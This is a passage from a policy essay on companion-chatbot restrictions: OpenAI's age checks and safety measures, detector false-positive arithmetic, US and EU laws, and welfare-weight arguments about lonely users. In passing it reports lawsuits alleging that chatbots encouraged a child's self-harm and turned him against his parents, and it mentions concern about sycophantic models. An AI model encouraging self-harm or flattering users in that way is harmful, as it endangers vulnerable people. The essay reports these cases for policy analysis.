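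Adults can appeal at any time if an updated prediction has moved them into the teenage version. They send a live selfie, a government document or both, depending on the country, to Persona, an outside company. Persona deletes what they send within seven days of verification and tells OpenAI only their date of birth or estimated age. OpenAI says other adults have to check whether verification is available for their account.

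The appeal settles only the user's age. A 17-year-old with no friends can't ask for an exception on the grounds that the companion helps, and an adult who has no ID and fails the selfie check has no other way to prove their age. They can still use ChatGPT, though, so a mistake harms them much less than it would on an app that excluded minors altogether.

ChatGPT's main measures differ in whom they reach and in what users can do about them:

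| Measure | Whom it affects | What prompts it | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break reminders | Everyone, with more for teenagers | A long session | Ignore them |
| Encouragement to see other people | Users who seem too attached | What they write | Explain their circumstances in the chat |
| Rerouting | Users who raise sensitive or emotional topics | A single message | Ask which model is answering |
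| Safety notes | Users in rare, high-risk situations | Signs of serious danger in earlier chats | OpenAI's announcement describes no way to see or correct them |
| Teenage version | Users whose stated or predicted age is under 18 | Age given at sign-up or patterns of use | Adults can appeal with a selfie or document |

### How many people a detector would wrongly flag

OpenAI could go further and restrict warmth or time only for users who seem heavily attached. Even an accurate detector would mostly flag people who aren't heavily attached, because heavy attachment is rare. In its October post, OpenAI acknowledges the general problem and compares it to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000.

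ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, up from the 900 million that OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported in February. If 0.15% of the 1.2 billion were heavily attached, that would be 1.8 million people. Suppose, using invented accuracy figures, that a detector caught 90% of those people and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else.

*correct flags = 1.8 million × 90% = 1.62 million*

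*wrong flags = 1,198.2 million × 1% ≈ 12 million*

*share of flags that are correct = 1.62 ÷ (1.62 + 12) ≈ 12%*

The detector would wrongly flag about seven people for every one it flagged correctly, and it would miss another 180,000 attached users. For half the flags to be correct, it could wrongly flag only about one in 740 users who aren't attached, rather than one in 100.

Judging single messages would be even harder. Only 0.03% of messages show heightened attachment, so with the same error rates, fewer than 3% of flagged messages would actually show it. A developer can judge more accurately by waiting for a pattern across many messages, as Nguyen and colleagues recommend, but the user may become more attached in the meantime.

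There would be too many flags for people to check each one before the company acted. If a reviewer could read 500 cases a week, checking 13.6 million in a week would take about 27,000 reviewers. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that already cannot keep up with the disturbing content in ChatGPT. A company that acted on every flag would have to leave most decisions to software.

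### Who the wrongly flagged people would be

The total number of mistakes doesn't show whom they affect. Suppose a million of the users write in a second language, and the detector wrongly flags 3% of them instead of 1%. If they are no more attached than anyone else, it would flag 1,350 of them correctly and about 30,000 wrongly, so only about 4% of the flags in this group would be correct. Because the group makes up less than a thousandth of all users, the detector's overall accuracy would hardly change, and a company that published only the overall figure would hide the problem.

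Such differences could arise in ordinary ways. A second-language speaker might write "I need you" when they mean "I need your help". An autistic user might return to the same topic every evening because the routine is calming, and a detector might treat the repetition as compulsive. A detector might also misclassify messages in a dialect that was rare in its training examples. These are possibilities to test, and the size of each error would depend on the detector.

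Nguyen and colleagues provide some evidence that software can recognise worrying behaviour. Openly available models detected 12 of their 14 behaviours satisfactorily in at least one setup, judged against labels from human annotators. But some of the behaviours appeared in only a few users, so the results may not generalise well to other people. The participants were also all English-speaking adults, so the results are a poor guide to accuracy for teenagers or people writing in other languages. OpenAI's October post gives no error rates by language, dialect or disability.

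Isolated users could be flagged more often even if the detector worked the same way for everyone. Suppose 1.5% of isolated users were heavily attached, ten times the general rate. Out of a million isolated users, the same detector would flag about 23,000, roughly twice as many as in a typical million. More than half of these flags would be correct, so isolated users would be interrupted more often but would also benefit more per flag. If the detector instead counted talk of loneliness as a sign of attachment, it would wrongly flag many isolated people whose chatbot use was harmless.

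### Limits for everyone or only for some

Restricting only the users a detector flags affects far fewer people than a uniform limit does, even if seven out of eight flags are wrong. If 0.15% of users are heavily attached, a limit on everyone affects about 666 other people for each attached user. The detector in the example reduces that to about seven, but it misses one attached user in ten.

Whether seven is acceptable depends on what happens to the people flagged. A wrongly flagged user who sees a break reminder loses a few seconds, but one whose companion abruptly turns cold may lose much more. It therefore makes sense for developers to use only mild measures when the evidence is weak, and to require much stronger evidence before taking anything away. They could also let users explain themselves before a stronger limit takes effect, which would help people flagged by mistake.

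With uniform limits, a company doesn't have to search private conversations for signs of loneliness, and users don't have to wonder why their chatbot has changed when a friend's hasn't. Targeted limits may make people speak less openly if they think mentioning depression could trigger a restriction, and those with no one else to confide in would lose the most.

A uniform limit affects some users much more than others. A time cap, for example, mainly restricts heavy users. Developers who restrict by age don't have to read conversations for signs of distress, although OpenAI's age prediction still looks at the topics people discuss. Age limits also miss isolated adults, as China's rules do.

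OpenAI defends restricting users by age as a way to "treat adults like adults", according to eWeek's *ChatGPT’s New Age Detection System Includes ‘Selfie’ Verification*. On this view, adults may choose a warm chatbot even if it isn't good for them. An isolated adult can therefore still get the chatbot's support, but also remains exposed to its risks, with milder protections than a teenager.

For adults, the general rules come from the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI revised it in October 2025 to state more explicitly that models should support users' real-world relationships. A year later, it reorganised the document around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the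 new version similar in practice to the old one. OpenAI acknowledged in its *Model Spec* (2025) that the models people were using did not yet fully follow it.

### Subscriptions and lawsuits

Attachment can be profitable because an attached user has a reason to keep paying, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o only to subscribers. *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you* (Elgan, 2026) argues that OpenAI proved with its teenage version that it can make ChatGPT less harmful, and that it leaves adults with the more harmful version because harm is profitable.

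OpenAI could offer adults the stricter version, since it already exists, but that doesn't show that they would be better off with it or that profit is the reason they don't get it. OpenAI would have the same policy if it were respecting adults' choices. It says that it intends to optimise answers for users' benefit, and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". That leaves the company to decide which time is beneficial, and it could classify an isolated person's nightly conversation either way.

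OpenAI has also made changes that lost it goodwill among attached users. It listed a reduction in unhealthy emotional reliance among the improvements in GPT-5, which many GPT-4o users found cold. If the company cared only about keeping attached users, it would have had little reason to make that change, although it also had to consider its reputation and lawsuits.

Lawsuits push developers towards caution. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that a court had combined several cases about ChatGPT and mental health into a single proceeding in California, and that the plaintiffs' lawyers planned to file more. Character.AI named legal difficulties among the reasons for its bankruptcy. A family can sue over a death that followed months of conversations with a chatbot, but someone who becomes lonelier because a chatbot turned formal may never think of suing, and would find it hard to prove the cause.

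A company that looks only at its legal risk will tend to count the harms of an AI's warmth and overlook the harms of removing it. It may also prefer blanket limits, because with a targeted system it would have to explain every case the system missed. If it flagged someone and then did nothing, the record of the flag could weaken its legal position.

Together, the two pressures can produce strict rules for teenagers and looser ones for adults. Harm to a child brings the greatest legal and public pressure, and OpenAI shows no adverts in the teenage version, so it loses little advertising revenue by discouraging long sessions there. Adults bring in more money, and a developer can more easily argue that they chose the risk. These pressures give developers little reason to find out how isolated users fare, because they could face criticism if either the chatbot or its limits turned out to be harming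 those users.

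## How do laws elsewhere treat uneven benefits and harms?

Companies have little reason to find out whether their limits hurt isolated users, but lawmakers could require them to. Outside China, most recent laws and bills on companion chatbots aim to protect children, and they differ greatly in how much support they still allow. Some require only notices and help in a crisis. Others limit what a chatbot may say or how long a child may use it, and a few would end people's access altogether.

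| Law or bill | Status | Whom it covers | Effect on emotional support |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243 | In force | All users, with extra duties towards known minors | Stays available, with notices and crisis referrals |
| New York's 2025 companion law | In force | All users | Stays available, with notices and crisis referrals |
| California's SB 1119 | Signed September 2026; main duties start July 2027 | Minors | Stays available, with time limits and alerts to parents |
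| New York's S9051B | Signed October 2026; takes effect January 2027 | Minors and users of unchecked age | Chatbots may not simulate a relationship |
| Federal GUARD Act | Awaiting a Senate vote in late June 2026 | Minors | No AI companions |
| Illinois's 2025 therapy law | In force | Everyone | No therapy from AI alone |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Applies since February 2025 | Includes people vulnerable through age, disability, or social or economic situation | Stays available unless it exploits them harmfully |

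### Notices and crisis referrals

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) lets everyone keep talking to the chatbots it covers. It applies to any chatbot that gives human-like answers, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship across conversations. General assistants such as ChatGPT can also fit that description, according to *SB 1119* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a later bill.

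A company must tell users that a chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might think it was human. It may not offer the chatbot without a published plan for responding to suicidal thoughts that includes referrals to a crisis line. If the company knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind them at least every three hours to take a break. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025) explains that New York's 2025 law has similar provisions. New York requires reminders every three hours that the chatbot is not human, for adults as well as minors.

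These duties do isolated users little harm. A reminder that a companion isn't human might hurt someone with no human friends, but they can ignore it and keep talking. The benefit is harder to predict because it depends on the service a user is referred to, and the 988 crisis line went more than 14 months without its option for LGBTQ young people.

A law that allows minors to use a service may still lead a company to exclude them. ITIF describes Character.AI's ban on under-18s as a response to SB 243, although the law didn't require a ban and the company was also facing lawsuits. The law lets anyone injured by a violation sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. A company may decide that young users are not worth that risk, especially if they bring in little money.

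### Limits on time, memory and warmth

California's SB 1119 restricts support more directly. It imposes time limits on minors and requires companies to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026). Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law on 10 September 2026. Lawmakers named it after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT.

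By default, the version the Assembly committee considered in July would have ended a child's conversation after one hour and limited use to two hours a day. Companies would also have had to delete each conversation within 48 hours. Only a parent could have changed these settings.

How such defaults affect children depends on what their parents know and do. A girl whose parents understand why she talks to a chatbot every evening can get more time with it and have it remember more, while a girl who can't tell her parents is left with the default, even if she needs the support more. But the California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, which supported the bill, argued that strict defaults help parents who can't keep up with every new control. Children whose parents have little time may therefore be the most protected by the defaults and also the least likely to get an exception.

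The July version also barred a chatbot from trying to diagnose or treat a child unless federal law regulated the chatbot. This exemption would let approved clinical tools continue, but it may help few children if other companies find federal requirements as hard to meet as Woebot did. Business groups complained that the ban did not distinguish harmful conduct from ordinary, well-meant conversation. If they are right, a cautious company might have its chatbot avoid the subject of depression, and an underserved teenager would lose a place to talk about it without gaining a therapist.

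From July 2027, SB 1119 also requires companies to assess risks before releasing a new or substantially changed companion chatbot, and to submit to independent audits, according to the bill summary published by CalMatters (2026). The July version of the bill required the assessment to consider differences between age groups, children's known vulnerabilities and evidence from actual use.

This could reveal that a chatbot harms some children more than others. But the July version counted only harms "proximately caused by the use of a companion chatbot". If a time limit left a friendless boy more depressed, that harm would not count, because the limit caused it rather than the chatbot. A company could therefore carry out a thorough assessment without examining whether its restrictions harmed anyone.

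A New York law that Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026 bans a dozen kinds of "unsafe" chatbot features in conversations with minors, according to *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026). The banned features include simulating a human relationship as well as encouraging self-harm. A lonely teenager could still talk to a chatbot, but the chatbot could not act as a friend.

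As introduced in January, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051* (2026) barred a chatbot from presenting itself to a minor as a friend, coach or counsellor, or calling itself "I". The chatbot also could not ask about the user's feelings unprompted, or use personal information the user had shared more than 12 hours earlier. Lawmakers amended the bill before passing it, so the final law may not include all of these limits.

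Read literally, the January version would have barred even a well-being app such as Flourish, which seemed to help college students slightly, from opening a chat by asking a 17-year-old how they felt. The same question can invite dependence on one app and encourage someone to call a friend on another, but a ban on it would apply to both.

New York's final law doesn't seem to exempt clinical tools. Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), a blog post that quotes the text, lists exemptions only for customer service, for research, efficiency or technical help, and for a business's internal use. A mental health app for teenagers would not obviously qualify, though it could still operate if it avoided the banned features.

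The law's limits also apply to users whose age the company has not checked, so an adult who can't pass or won't take an age check gets the same chatbot as a child. LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, reports that companies must offer at least one way to check age without a government document and must delete the data afterwards.

### Bars on companions and on AI therapy

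The GUARD Act, a federal bill introduced by Senator Josh Hawley, would go further and ban AI companions for everyone under 18. It would also require chatbots to tell users of all ages that they are neither human nor qualified professionals. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 30 April 2026, according to *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), published by Hawley's office.

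The GUARD Act has no exception for parental consent (ITIF, *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids’ Best Interests on AI Companions*, 2026). A family whose autistic son rehearses difficult conversations with an AI companion could not choose to let him keep using it. But a child would not lose out merely because their parents were absent or disapproving, as could happen under SB 1119 or the CHAT Act.

Other members of Congress prefer to keep companions available with more safeguards. Senators John Curtis and Adam Schiff introduced the SAFE KIDS Act in June to address children's reliance on chatbots for emotional support and company, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026). The House passed its own package on children's online safety that month. In August a Senate committee advanced four competing proposals, and several senators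 had called the House package "toothless", Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports.

The clearest case of a politician rejecting a bill because people would lose access is Governor Newsom's 2025 veto of California's AB 1064. The bill would have barred companies from offering minors a companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of, for example, encouraging self-harm. It is hard to guarantee that a chatbot will never do this, and Newsom warned that the bill could "unintentionally lead to a total ban" for minors. His stated concern was young people's use of AI in general, rather than children with nobody else to talk to.

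Illinois has restricted AI therapy rather than AI companionship. Its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, in force since August 2025, prohibits anyone from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional provides it. Professionals may use AI for paperwork and other support, but may not leave therapeutic conversations to it. The act exempts religious counselling, peer support and self-help materials that don't claim to be therapy.

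This law is more likely to affect underserved users than isolated ones. Someone who wants company can still talk to ChatGPT or Replika, because neither is sold as therapy. But people who can't afford a therapist lose apps designed for treatment, though they can still have the same conversations with general chatbots. The Associated Press reported in September 2025 that some therapy apps had blocked users in states with such bans. Whether those users were worse off depends on how good the apps were and what people used instead.

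### Europe, Britain and Australia

The EU's AI Act is unusual in explicitly covering economic disadvantage. Article 5 bans AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation". The ban applies only if the system materially distorts someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It would not stop a chatbot from comforting an unemployed man, but it might apply if the chatbot used his debts to pressure him into a harmful purchase.

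The act's examples of such situations are extreme poverty and membership of an ethnic or religious minority, so having no friends may not count. A lonely, wealthy user might have to rely on the act's separate ban on harmful manipulation. Both bans target exploitation rather than warmth, so they offer some protection without taking support away. But they may be hard to enforce, because someone has to show how the chatbot changed a person's behaviour and why that was harmful.

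Italy's data protection regulator blocked the Replika app in February 2023, citing risks to minors and emotionally fragile people. In 2025 it fined Replika's developer €5 million for failures that included having no adequate way to check users' ages. Data protection law is poorly suited to deciding whether a lonely adult is better off with an AI companion, though it gives a regulator good grounds to ask whether a company may process that person's secrets.

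Britain's Online Safety Act, as passed in 2023, was written mainly for services where users encounter each other's content. In 2024 the regulator, Ofcom, explained that the Act covers chatbots that users create and share with others, which left private conversations with a company's own chatbot less clearly covered. Australia also focuses on content, through industry codes that took effect in March 2026 and require companion chatbots to keep sexual material and encouragement of self-harm away from children. Neither approach restricts companionship itself, so a teenager could keep a chatbot that avoids such content.

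### Did lawmakers consider people who would lose support?

In California, the Assembly committee's analysis of SB 1119 quotes research that companions can help people during stress, loss or illness, or when they have little access to human support. It also quotes Minnesota's attorney general, who warned that such products may appear to meet vulnerable people's immediate needs but lead to a loss of social skills and motivation. The July version of the bill required help for children who expressed suicidal thoughts, but it offered no alternative to those who had lost only companionship.

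The committee's list of supporters and opponents includes schools, child-safety groups and business associations, but no disability organisation or mental health provider. Child-safety groups mostly pushed for stricter limits. One teachers' union wanted a clear ban on programming chatbots to simulate affection or friendship with children. Two other groups wanted to borrow from New York's bill, and the committee suggested that the bill's author consider doing so.

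Clinicians took part elsewhere, mostly in favour of regulation. More than 300 mental health practitioners endorsed New York's bill, according to The Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigned for it. The California Legislature lists the state's branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics among the supporters of SB 243. The California Behavioral Health Association backed a later bill to strengthen that law, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. Clinicians see patients whom chatbots may have harmed, so their support deserves weight. They are less likely to see teenagers who are coping with a chatbot's help and have never been to a clinic.

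### The case that bans hurt children who benefit

ITIF makes the fullest argument against bans. It says a safe companion can offer support at any hour, help someone practise social skills, and let young people explore parts of themselves they aren't comfortable showing in real life. It argues that a ban would take this away from every child because some products are badly designed, and would treat a 13-year-old and a 16-year-old alike when even two 16-year-olds can differ greatly in maturity.

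*How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), from ITIF, proposes letting parents mark a device as belonging to a child and requiring apps with age-restricted content to check for that mark. Lawmakers would also set standards for licensed AI professional services, require a response to children's suicidal conversations and fund more research. They would not impose time limits or require age checks for every user. Ambrose counts nearly 100 state bills on chatbots by August 2026 and fears a patchwork of rules that protects few children.

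The argument is strongest for a teenager who has a real need, a reasonably safe chatbot and nobody else to ask. But ITIF mostly shows that young people use companions, rather than that they benefit from them. It also says that most young people see companions as tools rather than friends. If so, most would lose little from a ban on simulated friendship, and the argument depends on a minority whose outcomes nobody has measured well.

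Relying on parents also affects children unevenly, because a child with attentive parents would get a carefully adjusted chatbot, while a neglected child might get no protection at all. ITIF's preferred policy therefore preserves support for isolated children but leaves some of them to face the chatbot's risks without a parent's help.

ITIF also expects courts to strike down the GUARD Act because it restricts so much speech. Staff of California's Assembly committee, by contrast, cite the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who argues that an AI has no right to free speech, though restricting it might violate people's rights. A user who loses a companion could therefore claim in court a right to hear what it says. A Florida judge rejected Character.AI's free-speech defence in a lawsuit over a 14-year-old's suicide, but the case settled before a higher court could decide the question.

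### The case for proving safety first

Supporters of stricter rules reply that the children who need comfort most are also the easiest to harm, which Gill (2025), in *Synthetic companions, real risks*, calls a "vulnerability paradox". A withdrawn teenager may get the most relief from a companion but also be the most likely to depend on it, see fewer people or become distressed when it changes. Gill argues that companies should have to show that a companion supports young people's development before they offer it widely, just as society usually requires evidence that a medicine is safe before giving it to adolescents.

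The harms alleged in court are severe. The Assembly committee describes a Texas family who say that Character.AI's chatbots encouraged their autistic son to harm himself and turned him against his parents. Attorneys general from 42 jurisdictions have urged AI companies to test models for dangerous sycophancy before release and to recall products they cannot make safe. On this view, more caution is needed when a child has no friends and no therapist, because nobody may notice when a chatbot starts to harm the child.

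Lawsuits show how bad the outcome can be, but not how often it happens or whether isolated children are at greater risk. Gill cites a survey in which more than half of men who used AI for romance or sex were at risk of depression, but depression may have led them to use AI this way. Yutong Zhang and colleagues found no sign that isolated adults fared worse with AI companionship than other adults did.

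Drug regulators weigh benefits against risks, and may accept a risky drug for patients who have no other treatment. A similar test for AI companions would have to include isolated young people in trials and compare the chatbot with what they would really have without it, which some supporters of bans may not welcome. Gill opposes simply barring minors, because this would block help when they need it, and favours carefully supervised experiments.

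If only the largest companies can afford such trials, small mental health services might close, as Woebot did. Startups complained about the cost of SB 1119's assessments and audits. Public funding for trials would help small services afford them and make it easier to require separate results for isolated, poor and underserved users.

### What is known about the effect on access

No one has yet measured well how these laws have changed access to support. The industry group TechNet, in a mid-2026 letter opposing SB 1119, told California's lawmakers that there was "no empirical record" for judging SB 243. TechNet had an interest in delaying further rules, but the timing supports its point. New York's new law has not yet taken effect, and the main duties of SB 1119 begin in July 2027. Character.AI's ban and the therapy apps' withdrawal show that companies may respond to legal pressure by cutting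 people off, but they don't show how many people lost support or what happened to them.

Starting in July 2027, California's SB 243 requires companies to report to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many times they referred users to crisis services. The reports may not include personal information about those users. This protects people's privacy, but the reports can't show whether those referred were isolated, poor or uninsured, or whether anyone answered when they called.

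## How should gains to some users and losses to others be weighed?

Perfect data on who gains and loses from a restriction would not settle whether it is fair, because someone would still have to decide how much one person's loss counts against another's gain. An invented example shows how much can depend on that decision.

Suppose a company limits long evening conversations for 1,000 users. Of these, 800 have plenty of friends, and each ends up 0.1 points better off for a year on a ten-point scale of well-being. The other 200 are isolated, and each ends up 0.3 points worse off.

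*total = (800 × 0.1) − (200 × 0.3) = 80 − 60 = +20*

The average user gains 0.02 points, although every isolated user ends up worse off.

Some people would give isolated users' well-being more weight because they have less of it to begin with. If it counts double, the result reverses:

*weighted total = 80 − (2 × 60) = −40*

The break-even weight is 80 ÷ 60, or about 1.33. People should oppose this limit if they give an isolated user's well-being over a third more weight than a connected user's, and support it if they give it less. No experiment can show which weight is right, but better measurement can make the disagreement matter less. If the connected users gained 0.07 points instead of 0.1, the limit would cause a net loss of 4 points even with equal weights. The trials described earlier were not precise enough to distinguish 0.07 from 0.1.

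Now suppose that for 60% of the isolated users, the long conversations had been reducing their contact with other people, and they gain 0.4 points from the limit. The other 40% had nobody else to talk to and still lose 0.3 points.

*isolated users' average = (0.6 × 0.4) − (0.4 × 0.3) = +0.12*

Isolated users now gain slightly more on average than connected ones, but 80 of them are still worse off. Giving all isolated users double weight raises the total from 104 to 128, which makes the limit look better even though those 80 people lose. Extra weight would count against the limit only if it applied to those 80 people alone, and their weight would have to exceed 5.3 to make the total negative. Researchers who report a separate average for isolated users should therefore also look for differences among them, such as whether they have a therapist or live with family.

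An average can also hide a rare disaster. In the first example, the limit might spare one isolated user a crisis that would have left them three points worse off for ten years. That adds 30 to the total, or 60 if isolated users count double, which moves the weighted total from −40 to +20. A trial with a few hundred people could easily include nobody who would have had such a crisis.

### Weights for money and weights for well-being

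Economists call such multipliers welfare weights, and usually apply them to money. Allcott, Lockwood and Taubinsky (2019), in *Should We Tax Sugar-Sweetened Beverages?*, give the example of a household with a weight of 1.5, meaning that society values $1 held by the household as much as $1.50 held by the government. The usual justification is that an extra dollar helps a poorer person more.

Estimates differ on how quickly the value of money falls as people get richer. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting*, from the British finance ministry, lists estimates of 1.0, 1.3 and 1.5 for the exponent μ in this kind of formula:

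*weight = (average spending ÷ this person's spending)^μ*

For someone who spends half the average, these estimates give weights of 2, about 2.5 and about 2.8. The Treasury uses 1.0, though in this guidance only to compare costs and benefits in different years, rather than between rich and poor. The Department for Transport's *The role of distributional weights in transport appraisal* (2026) presents research on how British officials could use such weights when assessing transport projects.

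These numbers would not justify counting isolated users double in the example, because it measured well-being directly. A point of well-being is worth the same to a rich person as to a poor one, so extra weight requires the moral view that helping worse-off people matters more. Weights based on income would also give no extra weight to a well-paid user who has no friends.

### When a heavier burden can still be a benefit

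Taxes on sugary drinks raise a similar problem. Americans in households with incomes below $25,000 consume about 200 calories a day from these drinks, against 117 in households above $75,000, so poor people pay more of the tax. Allcott and colleagues argue that this does not show the tax harms them overall. People may drink too many sugary drinks because they don't know the health risks or struggle to control themselves. Economists call the harm such mistakes do to a person's future self an internality. If these mistakes harm poor people more, poor people may also gain more from cutting back.

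For example, suppose a tax costs a poor household $30 a year and a rich one $15. Both drink less, and the health benefits they had overlooked exceed the enjoyment they give up, by $40 for the poor household and $5 for the rich one. The poor household pays twice as much tax but ends up $10 better off, while the rich one ends up $10 worse off. Giving the poor household extra weight now strengthens the case for the tax. Concern for the worst off can therefore support a restriction or count against it, depending on whether the restriction leaves them better or worse off.

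The same reasoning could apply to a time limit that interrupts isolated users most often, but harm alone does not justify such a limit. Allcott and colleagues point out that someone may know a drink is unhealthy and reasonably decide it is worth it. A widow might likewise accept some risk of dependence in return for company every evening. The argument supports the limit only if she would choose to talk less once she understood the effects and could control her use.

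People seem to overestimate chatbots in some cases and underestimate them in others. In the French trial by Fréget and colleagues, people found daily personal conversations pleasant but became lonelier. In the short experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, people underestimated how much an AI companion would help. Neither result shows whether such mistakes harm isolated people more than others.

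Someone who values a drink highly can pay a tax on it and keep drinking it, and the government can spend the revenue on poor people. A cap on conversations raises no money, and users can't pay to avoid it unless the company sells exemptions, which would favour the rich.

The benefit of a tax on sugary drinks depends on how much people change their behaviour. Allcott and colleagues estimate that a 10% rise in price cuts purchases of these drinks by about 14%. Some of the health benefit would disappear if buyers switched to sugary snacks. A chatbot limit would likewise lose some of its benefit if people moved to an app with fewer safeguards.

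### Limits that people can refuse

A single rule for everyone will usually hurt some people. *Libertarian Welfarism* (Korobkin, 2009) gives the example of compulsory airbags, which harm a buyer who would have been better off spending the money on a trip. To reduce this problem, *Regulation for Conservatives* (Camerer, Issacharoff and colleagues, 2003) proposes asymmetric paternalism, which favors rules that greatly help people who make mistakes and do little or no harm to everyone else.

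A break reminder comes close to meeting this test. If 100 of 1,000 users stay up too late by mistake, and a reminder helps each of them by 0.1 points but annoys the other 900 by 0.001 points each, the total is 10 − 0.9, or about +9. A fixed cap might help the first 100 more, by 0.3 points each, but set the others back 0.05 points each, for a total of 30 − 45, or −15.

If a company lets users opt out of a limit, the people who most need it may be the ones who refuse it. In the earlier example of 200 isolated users who differed from each other, the compulsory limit would harm 80 and benefit 120. If all 80 opted out, they would avoid losing a combined 24 points. But if half of the 120 also opted out, they would miss out on a combined gain of 24 points, and the total would be the same as under the compulsory limit.

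An option between a reminder and a cap is to let users set their own limit in advance and make it slow to undo. If changes took a day to take effect, for example, someone could not cancel a midnight limit at 11:59. Some people already want this kind of limit. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (Vecchione, Ye and colleagues, 2026) followed 18 Americans who used general chatbots for emotional support, some of whom limited their own sessions when they felt they were relying on the chatbots too much. The paper calls for chatbots to support stopping points that users choose.

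Some scholars defend compulsory rules when people's mistakes are serious enough. According to Sunstein's *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics*, even people who generally prefer gentle measures might support a mandate if the evidence is very strong, as it is for seatbelts. The evidence on chatbots is far weaker. It may justify compulsory limits on particular dangers, such as encouraging suicide, but not a general ban on AI companionship for adults.

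### What a price can and cannot reveal

How much people would pay to keep a companion, or would have to be paid to give it up, depends on how much money they have, so these amounts are a poor way to compare users' losses. If two users would lose the same amount of well-being in a week without their companions, but the poorer one would accept $40 and the richer one would want $200, adding up these amounts would treat the richer user's loss as five times as large. Asking what they would pay could be even more misleading, because the poorer user may have only $10 to spare.

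Welfare weights can roughly correct for this, but not for dependence. A smoker might demand a lot of money to go a week without cigarettes and still wish they had never started. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. The amount such a person would ask to be paid to give up the AI would probably reflect how much they wanted it rather than how much they liked it.

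An AI companion may also change what its user wants. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) reports that participants initially preferred people to AI for emotional support, and warns that repeated use may weaken that preference. Someone might therefore ask for little money to give up a chatbot at first, and much more after months of use. Economists disagree about which of a person's conflicting preferences to respect, and the later amount is not obviously a better measure of how much that person would lose under a restriction.

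Finally, the price someone puts on a chatbot depends on their alternatives. One person Vecchione and colleagues interviewed wished they had somebody to talk through their feelings with, but had only a bot. Someone in that position might pay a lot to keep the bot, but far less if they made a friend. A high price is a good reason not to take the chatbot away without a replacement, but it doesn't show that the chatbot is good.

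### Priority to the worst off

One view is that a gain or loss matters more the worse off the person is. This is the usual reason for giving isolated users double weight. It also means that small gains for people who were already doing well can't justify a limit.

It can be hard to say who is worst off, though. A friendless engineer, an uninsured cleaner with a close family and a teenager whose chatbot is reinforcing a delusion are badly off in different ways. A limit might deprive the engineer of some company but save the teenager's life. People who give priority to the worst off would then have a strong reason to restrict the chatbot, even though isolated users lose on average.

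Critics also object that if the view counted only the worst-off person, one small loss to that person could block a measure that helped thousands. Most supporters can avoid this by giving the worst off more weight rather than all of it, but they then have to choose how much. As the first example shows, the choice between a weight of 1.2 and 1.5 can change the conclusion.

On this view, a ban is hard to justify if it takes support from people who have no other, unless it prevents harms as grave as the teenager's. Milder limits are easier to defend because they can target those harms and leave most of the comfort in place. If a limit would still make things worse for people who are already badly off, their priority is a reason to give them something in return.

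### Adults' choices and the right to take risks

Others object to adding up gains and losses at all, because it treats adults' lives as something for officials or companies to optimise. Disabled people have particular reason to worry about this, because institutions have often stopped them from taking ordinary risks for their own protection. Disability advocates call the freedom to take such risks "the dignity of risk".

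Bye and Kuhlmann (2026), in *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism*, apply a similar argument to chatbots. They accept that chatbots can cause serious harm, but object to presuming that someone with a close relationship with an AI is confused. They argue that neurodivergent users often know exactly what the AI is and find that it suits how they think. Without an AI, some people would talk to no one. They compare this to prescribing addictive drugs, where doctors assess each patient's risk instead of assuming that everyone will become dependent.

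Bye and Kuhlmann also give a reason official estimates may undercount benefits. If people expect ridicule for admitting that an AI matters to them, they will keep quiet. Researchers will then find few people who benefit, and designers may take this as evidence that a restriction does little harm.

The gains can be practical as well as emotional. *I Use ChatGPT to Humanize My Words* (2026) found that autistic users relied on ChatGPT to organise tasks, regulate their emotions, translate between autistic and non-autistic ways of communicating and affirm their identity. It also describes a risk that ChatGPT could automate masking, the hiding of autistic traits to fit in. An autistic adult may be better placed than a regulator to judge whether the benefits justify that risk.

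There are two main replies. The first is that dependence can weaken the autonomy that the argument is meant to protect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that supportive relationships can strengthen people's autonomy by building confidence, but raises the concern that AI companions may reduce it by encouraging addictive behaviour. The second is that users may not know how a conversation affects them over a year, even though they know what it means to them. The French participants who enjoyed their chats could not easily have noticed that the chats were making them lonelier.

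Neither reply justifies treating every attached adult as incompetent. Assessing people one by one, as doctors do, would be fairer in principle, but software that looks for rare dependence will wrongly flag many people. Respect for choice is therefore a strong reason to give adults limits they can see, adjust and refuse, rather than bans. Rules against deceiving users are consistent with that respect, because people can't make an informed choice about a product that misleads them.

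### Profiting from loneliness

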